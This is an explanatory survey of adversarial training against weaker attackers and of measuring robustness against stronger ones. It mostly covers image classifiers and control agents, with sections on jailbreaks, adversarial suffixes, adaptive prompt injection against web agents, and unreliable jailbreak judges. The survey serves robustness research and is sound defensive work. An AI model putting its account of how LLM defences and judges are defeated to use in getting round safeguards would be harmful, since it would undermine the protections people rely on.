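# Adversarial training against a weaker attacker: does the protection hold against a stronger one?

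## Adversarial training and the ways an attacker can be limited

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. The developer attacks the model while it is learning and trains it on the inputs or situations where the attack makes it fail. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can change the label a classifier gives a picture. They later applied it to programs that play games or control robots, and to language models. The attacker the developer uses during training (the training attacker) is nearly always weaker than the one the finished model may face in an evaluation or in use (the test attacker).

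Suppose a simulated robot learns to walk while an attacker can falsify its sensor readings for ten of every thousand time steps. The robot stumbles, learns to catch itself, and ends up walking well. Then it meets an attacker that falsifies the readings at all thousand steps. The robot may have learned to rely less on any single reading, which would still help. Or it may have learned only to ride out a short disturbance until the true readings return, and against the stronger attacker they never do. Both outcomes look the same during training. When does training against the weaker attacker protect against the stronger one?

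### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimization problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, for instance an image as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. Both come from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, chosen from the set $S$ of permitted changes, which is also called the threat model. In image work, $S$ usually contains every change that moves no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, the attack budget.

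The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* points out that the attacker moves second, so it knows $\theta$ and can tailor its change to those parameters.

The developer takes a small batch of examples, runs an attack to find a damaging $\delta$ for each, and updates the parameters to lower the loss on the changed inputs. The justification is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the maximum loss is the ordinary gradient of the loss at the $\delta$ that produces that maximum. The theorem requires the exact maximum, which is impractical to compute for a neural network at every training step. According to the tutorial, training works better in practice the closer the attack comes to the true maximum.

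### Two attacks on images

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value increases the loss. FGSM takes one step, moving every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. For logistic regression, where the model's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, this is exactly the worst permitted change. A deep network's loss is curved, so a single step can miss the worst change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed rather than optimality. Its speed made it useful for training. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues' network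 misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. After training on such images, the same kind of network misclassified 17.9%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. FGSM is the special case of one step with $\alpha=\varepsilon$. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, on pixel values between 0 and 1.

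To test how close PGD comes to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but granted that there might be isolated points with a much higher loss that such searches rarely find.

### Agents and language models

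An agent in reinforcement learning takes a series of actions, so a bad action, unlike a misclassified photograph, affects everything that follows. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into a probability for each action. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over that run, usually with later rewards counting for less. In adversarial training, the developer maximizes the expected return while the attacker tries to minimize it by falsifying what the agent observes or by altering the environment, for example its friction.

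Attackers of language models work on text. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) that a search program adds to the end of a request to jailbreak the model. The string is often gibberish to a person. The natural budget for this attack is the number of tokens. Because tokens are discrete, the search cannot follow a gradient in tiny steps as PGD does and has to try replacing tokens with others.

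### Five ways to be weaker

The most familiar way to limit an attacker is to give it a smaller budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The network was at least as accurate at smaller budgets as at 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply at budgets slightly above 0.3.

An attacker targeting an agent can also be limited to an attack window, the time steps during which it may act. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) sets $b_t$ to 1 if the attacker acts at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and requires $\sum_t b_t \le \Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ is far smaller than the episode length $L$. Raising $\Gamma$ to $L$ allows an attack at every step, as in the walking-robot case. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked already trained control agents on every frame, in only the first or second half of the episode, or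 on every $n$th frame, and found early or frequent interference especially harmful. Their agents carry a memory from step to step, so corruption in that memory can persist after the attack ends.

The budget and window decide which changes are in $S$. An attacker that can use any change in $S$ may still be weak if it fails to find the worst one, for example because it takes too few search steps. Mądry and colleagues trained a network against 7-step PGD on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 50.0% of images correctly under that same attack, and 45.8% when the attacker took 20 steps with the same budget. Extra steps may hardly matter on an easier problem. The tutorial's MNIST network was trained against 20 steps, and doubling them at test time raised its error from 2.83% to 2.86%.

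An attacker can also be limited by what it knows about the model. A white-box attacker can use the model's parameters to compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only query the model or build its attack on a substitute network, and that attack may not transfer. The CIFAR10 network classified 64.2% of images correctly when the 7-step attack was computed on a separately trained copy, compared with 50.0% when it was computed on the network itself. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training on images made by attacking similar networks, but Mądry and colleagues objected that a white-box PGD attacker still reliably fools networks trained this way.

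Finally, the attacker may have no chance to adapt to the finished model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using full knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model. An attacker used in training cannot quite do this, because the model keeps changing. PGD is barely out of date, since it recomputes its attack from the current parameters every time, but an attacker that is itself a trained network can fall much further behind. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which the developer trains an attacker against the original agent, freezes that attacker, and then trains the agent against it. The agent can overfit to this one opponent and stay vulnerable to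 others.

Tests can limit attackers in the same way. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) studies attackers who plant instructions in what AI agents see as they operate web pages. The non-adaptive attacker uses a fixed pop-up and landing page for each attack, while the adaptive attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise the page after each response.

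Adapting an attack well to a particular defence is hard, even for researchers who try. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have broken them all. For control agents, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that the settings that produce the strongest learned attacker against one agent are often ineffective against another. They ran 2,328 learned attackers against each agent, whereas earlier work had typically used 30 to 200.

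### The easy direction

Suppose the test attacker is the weaker one. Call its set of permitted changes $T$, and let $T$ lie entirely inside the training attacker's set $S$. For any input, the worst change in the smaller set can be no worse than the worst change in the larger set. The inequality survives averaging, so

$$L_T(\theta) \le L_S(\theta),$$

where $L_S(\theta)$ is the average loss under the worst changes in $S$, and $L_T(\theta)$ the same for $T$. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call this learning with a foreseen adversary. If the developer gets $L_S$ below some threshold, $L_T$ is below it too, whatever the test attacker does within $T$.

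The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. When the classifier answers wrongly, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the average worst-case loss is 0.05, then at most about 7% of inputs have a permitted change that makes the classifier answer wrongly.

There is a catch, which is that the developer never sees $L_S$. PGD reports the loss at the worst change it found, and that figure is a lower bound on the loss at the worst change there is. A low figure can mean a robust model or a poor search. The guarantee needs the training search to have found the true maximum, or some other method that bounds the maximum from above. (It also needs the result to hold on new data as well as on the training examples, a problem that ordinary training shares.)

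An experiment with agents suggests how the condition can fail. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, each against observations falsified by one fixed amount. Each agent was robust to changes of the size it had trained on, but this robustness carried over poorly to much larger changes and, more surprisingly, to much smaller ones. The training attacker always used its full strength, so the agent never practised against mild interference, and its training did not establish that the full-strength change was the worst one available.

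### Why the reverse has no guarantee

If the test attacker has every option in $S$ and some more, the same reasoning gives $L_T(\theta) \ge L_S(\theta)$, which does not limit how large $L_T$ can be. Changes outside $S$ never enter the training objective. One network may give the right answer for every pixel change up to 0.3 and fail at 0.31, while another may stay correct up to 0.5, and both can have the same training loss. Likewise, a policy for the walking robot that depends on 990 clean steps can earn the same return in training as one that does not.

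Protection may still hold against the stronger attacker, but it has to come from something other than the inequality, such as smoothness in what the model has learned. Dai and colleagues bound the difference between the two losses, called the transfer gap, under added assumptions of this sort.

If the test attacker is stronger only because it searches the same $S$ better, the training objective already covers the changes it will find. But the training attacker may have missed those changes, and a model can learn to defeat a particular search procedure without losing the weakness that the procedure was meant to find.

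### Why developers use weak attackers anyway

One reason to train against a weaker attacker is that stronger attacks take more computation. Each PGD step needs its own gradient computation, so training against a 7-step attack takes roughly eight gradient computations per batch, where ordinary training takes one. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, adversarial training took 36 hours on 128 of Google's TPU chip cores, while a substitute that pushes the loss to be nearly linear around each image took 7. For agents, a learned attacker is a second agent that must also be trained, which Andam and colleagues note roughly doubles the computation. Repeating their 2,328-attacker evaluation after every update would take far too much computation to be practical.

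The other reason is that a strong attacker can stop the model from learning at all. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although the same networks became accurate classifiers with ordinary training. Larger networks could learn under the same attack.

Agents face a harder version of the problem because an attack can make the task impossible. The reward-preserving study by Schott and colleagues gives the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. If the attacker scrambles all observations during the crossing and there is no other route, no amount of training will get the agent across, and it stops receiving the reward it was supposed to learn from. Attacks at every time step can have the same effect, which is one reason to use a short attack window. But the agent learns little if the attacks are too mild or too rare.

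Developers therefore often start with a weak attacker and strengthen it as the model improves. Andam and colleagues gradually raise the attacker's budget during training, and Schott and colleagues suggest in their survey doing the same with the frequency of attacks. How strong the attacker can become still depends on what the model can learn to withstand and on the developer's resources.

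## How the gap between training and test attackers is measured

To measure how much protection remains against a stronger attacker, researchers train several copies of a model, each against a different attack budget, then attack every copy at every budget and record the results in a grid. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, built such a grid for image classifiers on CIFAR10, using 20-step PGD as the test attacker and pixel budgets on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Each entry is the robust accuracy, the percentage of images the model still classifies correctly under attack.

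| Training budget | Test 0 | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 4 | Test 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

Each row is one model, and each column compares the models under the same attack. On the diagonal, the training and test budgets are equal, which is called matched training. Above the diagonal, the test attacker is stronger than the training attacker.

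Two entries in each column serve as controls. The top entry is for a model with no adversarial training ("untrained" for short). At a test budget of 1, this model gets 57.9% of images right, so most of an 80% score there would come from ordinary training. The diagonal entry shows what adversarial training could have achieved against that column's attacker.

### Retained benefit

The two controls make it possible to express the value of weak training as a single number. Let $E_0$ be the untrained model's error rate, $E_{\text{weak}}$ the weakly trained model's and $E_{\text{match}}$ the matched model's, all under the test attacker. The retained benefit is

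$$R = \frac{E_0 - E_{\text{weak}}}{E_0 - E_{\text{match}}}$$

In an invented example, the untrained model fails on 90% of inputs under the test attacker, the weakly trained model on 50% and the matched model on 40%. Weak training removes 40 points of error and matched training removes 50, so $R = 40/50 = 80\%$.

In Hou and Liu's grid, at a test budget of 8, training at a budget of 1 retains about 48% of the benefit, training at 2 retains about 67%, and training at 4 retains about 85%. These percentages differ on other data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, training at a budget of 1 retains only about 20% at the same test budget.

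$R$ can also be negative, when training against a weaker attacker leaves the model worse off than no adversarial training. Hou and Liu ran a similar experiment on a program that sorts news stories by topic, with an attacker that replaces words with similar ones. A threshold from 0 to 0.9 sets how different the replacement may be. At a test threshold of 0.5, accuracy was 17.3% for the model without adversarial training, 16.3% for the model trained at 0.1, and 29.6% for the matched model. That gives $R \approx -8\%$, though the one-point drop in accuracy could easily be noise.

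The ratio $R$ becomes unreliable when matched training barely helps, because the denominator is then close to zero and a point or two of noise can change $R$ greatly. This can happen with strong attackers, since training against them can stop a model from learning at all, as it did with Mądry and colleagues' small networks.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces a measure that partly avoids this. It adds up a model's accuracies under an attack at six test budgets, then divides by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training against that attack achieves, using whatever training budget works best. The measure does not subtract the score of a model with ordinary training, so such a model still scores 7.3 out of 100 against attacks that limit the change to each pixel and 17.2 against attacks that limit the overall size of the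 change.

They use six budgets because results from a single budget can mislead. One of their models, trained against changes of limited overall size, seemed to withstand slight warping of the image, but tests with stronger warping showed that the robustness had not transferred. An earlier study, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), suggests how to choose the range. At the smallest budget, an adversarially trained model should be about as accurate as an ordinary model is on clean images. The largest budget should substantially lower even an adversarially trained model's accuracy, or distort the images enough to confuse people.

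### Two numbers that can mislead

Researchers often report how far a model's performance drops between the training attacker and the test attacker. This drop can be small because the model does badly against both. Hou and Liu's news classifier trained at a threshold of 0.7 was right 17.5% of the time at that threshold and 17.2% at 0.9, a drop of only 0.3 points. Guessing at random among the four news topics would have been right about 25% of the time.

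The other common figure is the improvement over no adversarial training, which can be large even when accuracy is well below that of matched training. On CIFAR10, training at a budget of 1 raised accuracy at a test budget of 8 from 0% to 20.5%, but matched training, at a budget of 8, reached 43.1%. With a larger network the gap was wider, 14.1% against 45.1%.

### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

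A test attacker, like a training attacker, can miss damaging changes. Researchers count the model as robust on an input whenever the search finds no damaging change, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made this point formally. They write $L(\theta)$ for the model's average loss under the worst permitted changes and $\hat L(\theta, f)$ for the loss under the changes that a particular attacker $f$ finds. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attacker:

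$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta, f) \ge 0$$

Obscurity, the error that a test attack misses but a stronger one could find, always makes a model look more robust than it is, and testing on more images does not reduce it. Ordinary sampling error can make a model look better or worse than it is, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

This matters for retained benefit because the attacker may miss more failures in one model than in another. In the invented example, the weakly trained model might really fail on 80% of inputs while the attacker finds failures on only 50%. The researcher would then report a retained benefit of 80%, when the true figure is $(90-80)/(90-40) = 20\%$. If the attacker instead misses failures in the matched model, the reported figure is too low.

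#### Gradient masking

A model has masked gradients if the gradient that PGD follows is missing, close to zero or too noisy to be useful, even though changes to the input that fool the model still exist. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence called PixelDefend, which alters each image to look more like the training images before the model classifies it. The alteration takes many steps of computation, and the gradient nearly vanishes as it passes back through them. Under the strongest attack its inventors had used, the defended model classified 75% of CIFAR10 images correctly.

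Uesato and colleagues then attacked it with SPSA, a method that needs no gradient. SPSA shifts all the pixels by small random amounts, first one way and then the opposite way, and compares the model's outputs. Averaging over many random shifts gives an estimate of which direction does the most damage. The attack reduced the model's accuracy to 10%.

Adversarial training did much better in the same study. A network trained using the method of Mądry and colleagues classified 47% of images correctly under a gradient attack and 51% under SPSA. Only 0.2% of images withstood the gradient attack but not SPSA. These results show little sign of gradient masking, although Uesato and colleagues call the evidence far from conclusive. They also cite earlier work in which training against a single-step attacker produced masked gradients. Training against a weak attacker can therefore produce a model that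 seems more robust than it is when tested with a weak attacker.

#### Too few search steps

Hou and Liu also tested their CIFAR10 models with the one-step FGSM. At a test budget of 8, the untrained model classified 21.1% of images correctly, the model trained at a budget of 1 classified 45.3% correctly, and the matched model 52.4%. The retained benefit was therefore 77%, compared with 48% for the same three models under 20-step PGD. Most of the difference comes from the weakly trained model, whose accuracy is 25 points lower under PGD than under FGSM, compared with a drop of 9 points for the matched model.

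Researchers usually give the test attacker more steps than the training attacker. In their 2019 transfer study, Kang and colleagues trained against 10 steps and tested with 50 for most attacks. For image warping, they trained against 30 steps and tested with 100, but were still not confident that 100 was enough.

#### Attacks made for another model

A third fault is making the attack examples once and reusing them on every model. Uesato and colleagues examined a defence that passes each image through a network trained to clean it up before classifying it. Its inventors had tested it on images made to fool the classifier alone, and in Uesato and colleagues' replication the defence classified 75% of such images correctly. When they ran PGD on the clean-up network and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%.

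This mistake can also inflate the measured accuracy of adversarially trained models, though less dramatically. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), an adversarially trained digit classifier was right on 94.9% of images when the attack targeted that model, 97.3% when it targeted a second model trained the same way, and 98.5% when it targeted an untrained model. The attack on the untrained model caused less than a third as many errors as the attack on the classifier itself. In a sound grid, the researcher runs the attack again for every entry.

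### What researchers now expect of a test

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, collected guidelines for testing defences after other researchers had quickly refuted most papers that proposed defences. For image classifiers, standard software now does part of this testing. AutoAttack runs four different attacks and, according to *Generalist++* (2025), is widely regarded as the most reliable test. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) measures how the accuracy of 30 defences falls over a range of attack budgets. Its combined attacks kept improving as the number of queries to the model rose from 4,000 to 12,000, so even a test that makes thousands of queries may stop too early.

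In one careful example, *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) train vision models on scenes drawn by a program. The program turns a list of numbers for lighting, layout and pose into an image and its correct answer. The training attacker searches those numbers for scenes on which the model does badly. For testing, they run six search methods with a million queries each, and try each model on the worst scenes found for all the others. They cannot confirm that any search has reached the true worst case, so they limit their claims to the worst error found.

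On three of their four tasks, the training methods looked much alike under weak test attackers and separated only under strong ones. Even under strong attackers, chance strongly affected the results. On one task, five training runs per method gave only about a 30% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they had seen (a statistical power of 0.3). Fifteen runs of their own method made its advantage clear, but two of those runs ended with a far larger worst-case error than the rest. A grid entry from a single training run can therefore be very inaccurate.

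No standard attack on language models is strong enough to serve as an equivalent of AutoAttack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that testers must design an adaptive attack for each defence and spend considerable computation on it. They did this for 12 published defences and achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of them, although most had originally reported rates near zero. They argue that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

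*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most evaluations of these defences still use a fixed list of known attacks. Such a list can rank two defences in the wrong order. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a model for which one defence is stronger in the fixed test and the other is stronger in the adaptive test.

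*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes two simple checks that can expose a poor attack on an image classifier. The attack should succeed more often with more computation, and it should always succeed when there is no limit on its changes, since it can then replace the picture with a different one. The second check is hard to apply to language models. Attackers often have no limit on what they may write to these models, yet automated attacks still fail against some of them, so a failed attack does not show that the test is faulty.

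### What a thorough test costs

Testing agents takes a lot of computation because the tester has to train new learned attackers for each agent. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) ran 2,328 attackers from three families. For one training method in one environment, the three families took 935, 275 and 172 CPU-hours, or 1,382 in total. Testing eight methods in three environments took about 33,168 CPU-hours. Training one of the agents took roughly two to three hours of wall-clock time.

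Using several families matters because each can rank agents differently. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, one of their agents earned a return of 4,681 against the first family, while a rival earned 4,397. Against the second family, the same agent earned 3,728 and the rival 4,469. A tester who used only the first family would have picked the first agent, even though the rival's worst return across the two families was higher.

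A five-by-five grid at this standard would take about 34,550 CPU-hours for one method in one environment. Most researchers instead test fewer budgets or use a weaker search, and a weaker search makes the agents look more robust than they are.

### Judging free-text answers

When an attacker tries to make a language model write something harmful, someone has to judge whether the reply is harmful, whereas an image classifier's answer is either right or wrong. There are usually too many replies for people to read, so researchers use another language model, or a classifier trained for the purpose, as an automated judge.

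The measured attack success rate can depend heavily on the choice of judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a purpose-built classifier with three general language models on the same replies. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, while the language models caught between 6% and 65%, so using them as judges would give much lower attack success rates.

How much does this affect retained benefit? Suppose a judge flags a share $r$ of the harmful replies and, by mistake, a share $f$ of the harmless ones. If the true attack success rate is $E$, the judge reports

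$$f(1-E) + rE = f + (r-f)E$$

A judge that makes the same errors on all three models distorts each success rate but leaves the retained benefit unchanged. Retained benefit is a ratio of two differences between success rates, so $f$ cancels in each subtraction and $r-f$ cancels in the division.

Judges do not make the same errors on every model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several judges with human labels on 6,642 replies to harmful requests, most of them sent with a jailbreak attack. On requests without an attack, one judge correctly labelled 45% of one model's replies and 58% of another's. Many of the judges did little better than chance. The test was hard because people labelled only replies that a different automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals. Taking a vote among judges did not solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all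 of them agreed on the wrong label.

A judge's false alarms also matter more when an attack samples more replies. Some attacks sample thousands and count as successful if the judge flags any of them. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand and 10,000 independent samples, the judge would almost certainly flag at least one harmless reply. A test attacker that samples more can therefore look stronger without getting any more harmful text out of the model. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms. Gao recommends that researchers publish each judge's error rates on a sample labelled by people and correct the success rate accordingly. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

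Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a defence may filter the model's replies with a program much like the judge, or with the judge itself. Such a defence will score almost perfectly no matter what gets past the filter. They also note that companies update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who later adds an entry to a grid may be testing a different model.

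### Other yardsticks

Researchers can also measure how much computation an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. This measure distinguishes between two models even when a persistent attacker eventually defeats both. For human attackers, the equivalent is the time a person needs to find a failure.

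## What can be proved about a stronger test attacker

If the test attacker can make every change the training attacker could and some others, a low training loss alone does not limit the damage. A guarantee needs something more, such as an assumption about the model or some access to the attacker. Dai and colleagues used an assumption about the model to derive what they believed was the first bound of this kind.

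### Splitting the gap

They call the training attacker's set of changes $S$ the source threat model, and the test attacker's larger set $T$ the target threat model. The developer wants a low $L_T(\theta)$ but can compute only $L_S^{\text{train}}(\theta)$, the average loss on the training examples under the worst changes in $S$. The difference has two parts:

$$L_T - L_S^{\text{train}} = \underbrace{(L_T - L_S)}_{\text{transfer gap}} + \underbrace{(L_S - L_S^{\text{train}})}_{\text{sampling gap}}$$

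The sampling gap exists because the training examples are only a sample of the data. Collecting more of them usually shrinks it. More examples do not close the transfer gap, since the training attacker changes each new example in the same limited ways. (The split takes for granted that the training attacker finds the worst change in $S$. If it doesn't, there is a third part, the obscurity that Uesato and colleagues defined.)

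### The variation bound

To bound the transfer gap, Dai and colleagues divide the classifier in two. A feature extractor $h$ turns the input into a list of numbers, and a top classifier $g$ turns those numbers into a score for each class. The variation of $h$ over $T$ is

$$V(h,T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\Big]$$

where $T(x)$ contains every permitted version of the input $x$. In words: take an image, find the two permitted versions of it whose features lie furthest apart, measure the distance between them, and average over images.

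The theorem also needs limits on how steep $g$ and the loss can be. A function has Lipschitz constant $c$ if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than $c$ times that distance. If the loss has constant $\rho$ and the top classifier has constant $\sigma$, then

$$L_T(\theta) - L_S(\theta) \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

For one image, let $x_T$ be the worst version in $T$ and $x_S$ the worst version in $S$. Since $S$ lies inside $T$, both versions are in $T$, so the distance between their features is at most the largest such distance within $T$. Their scores then differ by at most $\sigma$ times that largest distance, and their losses by at most $\rho\sigma$ times it. Averaging over images gives the bound.

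The trouble is that the developer doesn't know $T$ and so cannot compute $V(h,T)$.

### The expansion function

Dai and colleagues get around this by assuming an expansion function $s$, which links the variation the developer can measure to the variation that matters:

$$V(h,T) \le s\big(V(h,S)\big) \quad\text{for every } h \text{ the model class allows}$$

The function must be increasing and must shrink to zero as its argument does. The transfer gap is then at most $\rho\,\sigma\,s(V(h,S))$, so lowering the variation over $S$ lowers the bound, even if the developer knows neither $T$ nor $s$.

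Linear feature extractors have an expansion function. Doubling the attack budget doubles how far the attacker can move the features, so $s(v) = 2v$. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear $s$ also exists when the test attacker adds changes that are measured differently (for example, by overall size instead of size per pixel), provided there is a limit on how much more the extractor stretches some directions than others. Linear structure also helps with attack length. For a simplified language model, the 2025 paper *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* derives a bound that grows with the square root of the test attack's length.

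The assumption can fail for more flexible models. Suppose a feature stays constant under every pixel change up to 0.3 and jumps at 0.31. With a training budget of 0.3, its source variation is zero. With a test budget of 0.31, its variation is positive, so no $s$ with $s(0)=0$ can bound it. A model class that contains such a feature therefore has no expansion function for this pair of budgets. To assume that an expansion function exists is to assume that a model that is steady against the training attacker cannot be wildly unsteady against a slightly stronger one, which is nearly everything the developer wanted to know.

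There is some evidence that the assumption is at least roughly true of trained networks. Dai and colleagues measured variation on 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18, a standard image network, for each of two training attacks on CIFAR-10. One comparison was between pixel budgets of 8 and 16. In every comparison, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. They suggest this is because such networks are piecewise linear. But the definition covers every network in the class, including ones that training did not produce, and they say it is unclear whether an expansion function exists for neural networks.

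### What penalizing variation gained

The bound suggests a change to adversarial training. Variation regularization adds a penalty to the loss on each example, equal to $\lambda$ times the largest feature distance the training attacker can cause. In most of the experiments the features were the network's final class scores. These are the accuracies of the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Training attack | $\lambda$ | Clean images | Training attack | Pixel changes up to 12 | Warping | All attacks |
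|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes up to 8 | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Pixel changes up to 8 | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| Limited overall size | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Limited overall size | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 13.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |

In the last three columns, the test attacker can also use the training attack, so it is always stronger than the training attacker. "All attacks" adds recolouring and larger changes of limited overall size.

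For the CIFAR-10 model trained at a pixel budget of 8, the penalty added 5.6 points against a budget of 12 but took away almost 10 points on clean images. On ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, a similar gain of 3.2 points came with a loss of only 2.6 points on clean images. The penalty did not help the CIFAR-10 model against the larger changes of limited overall size, where accuracy fell from 24.9% to 24.4%. The gains against warping were much bigger, but accuracy there started very low.

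Dai and colleagues also added the penalty to perceptual adversarial training, where the attacker's budget limits how different the altered image can look from the original, as measured by another neural network. With the penalty, accuracy against the strongest perceptual attack rose from 9.8% to 30.8%, and clean accuracy did not fall.

They warn that the bound can be "quite loose" and may poorly predict the loss under an unforeseen attack. A small transfer gap also doesn't guarantee a useful classifier. A classifier that gives every image the same scores has zero variation and a zero transfer gap, but it can't tell images apart.

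A newer bound does not require one attack set to contain the other. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, consider a developer who learns of new attacks over time and fine-tunes the model on each. For each of $n$ sampled images, they measure how far each of two attacks can move the model's scores from their values on the clean image. They add the two distances for each image and average the sums over the sample. With high probability, the two adversarial losses differ by at most this average times a Lipschitz constant, plus a sampling error. For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the sampling error is about 1.4% of the largest possible loss.

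This theorem requires a loss that is bounded and has no jumps. The usual training loss is unbounded unless the network's scores are bounded, and the error rate, which people mostly care about, is computed from errors that jump from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. The bound is therefore more useful for choosing what to penalize than for certifying robustness. Penalizing the distance for known attacks raised accuracy under the worst of three successive attacks by 5.48 points.

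### A worked example

A linear classifier shows how protection can extend past the training budget. Suppose it sums 26 features, each multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. For an input of the positive class, one feature has strength 1.0, five have strength 0.3 and twenty have strength 0.1. Inputs of the negative class have the same values with the opposite sign. For a positive input, the weighted sum is the margin, and the classifier is right as long as the margin is above zero. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can lower every feature of that input by $\varepsilon$. The loss is the margin with its sign reversed, as in the models studied in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020).

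Under the training attack, a feature of strength $a$ with weight $w$ contributes $w(a-\varepsilon)$ to the margin, where $\varepsilon$ is the training budget. The best weight is 1 if $a$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ and 0 if $a$ is smaller, since a positive weight would then reduce the margin. Training therefore keeps exactly the features stronger than the training budget.

Without adversarial training, the classifier uses all 26 features. Its clean margin is $1.0 + 5\times0.3 + 20\times0.1 = 4.5$, and the attacker subtracts $\varepsilon$ from each feature.

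| Training budget | Features kept | Margin at test budget $\varepsilon$ | Fails at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | $4.5 - 26\varepsilon$ | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 6 | $2.5 - 6\varepsilon$ | 0.417 |
| 0.4 | 1 | $1 - \varepsilon$ | 1.0 |

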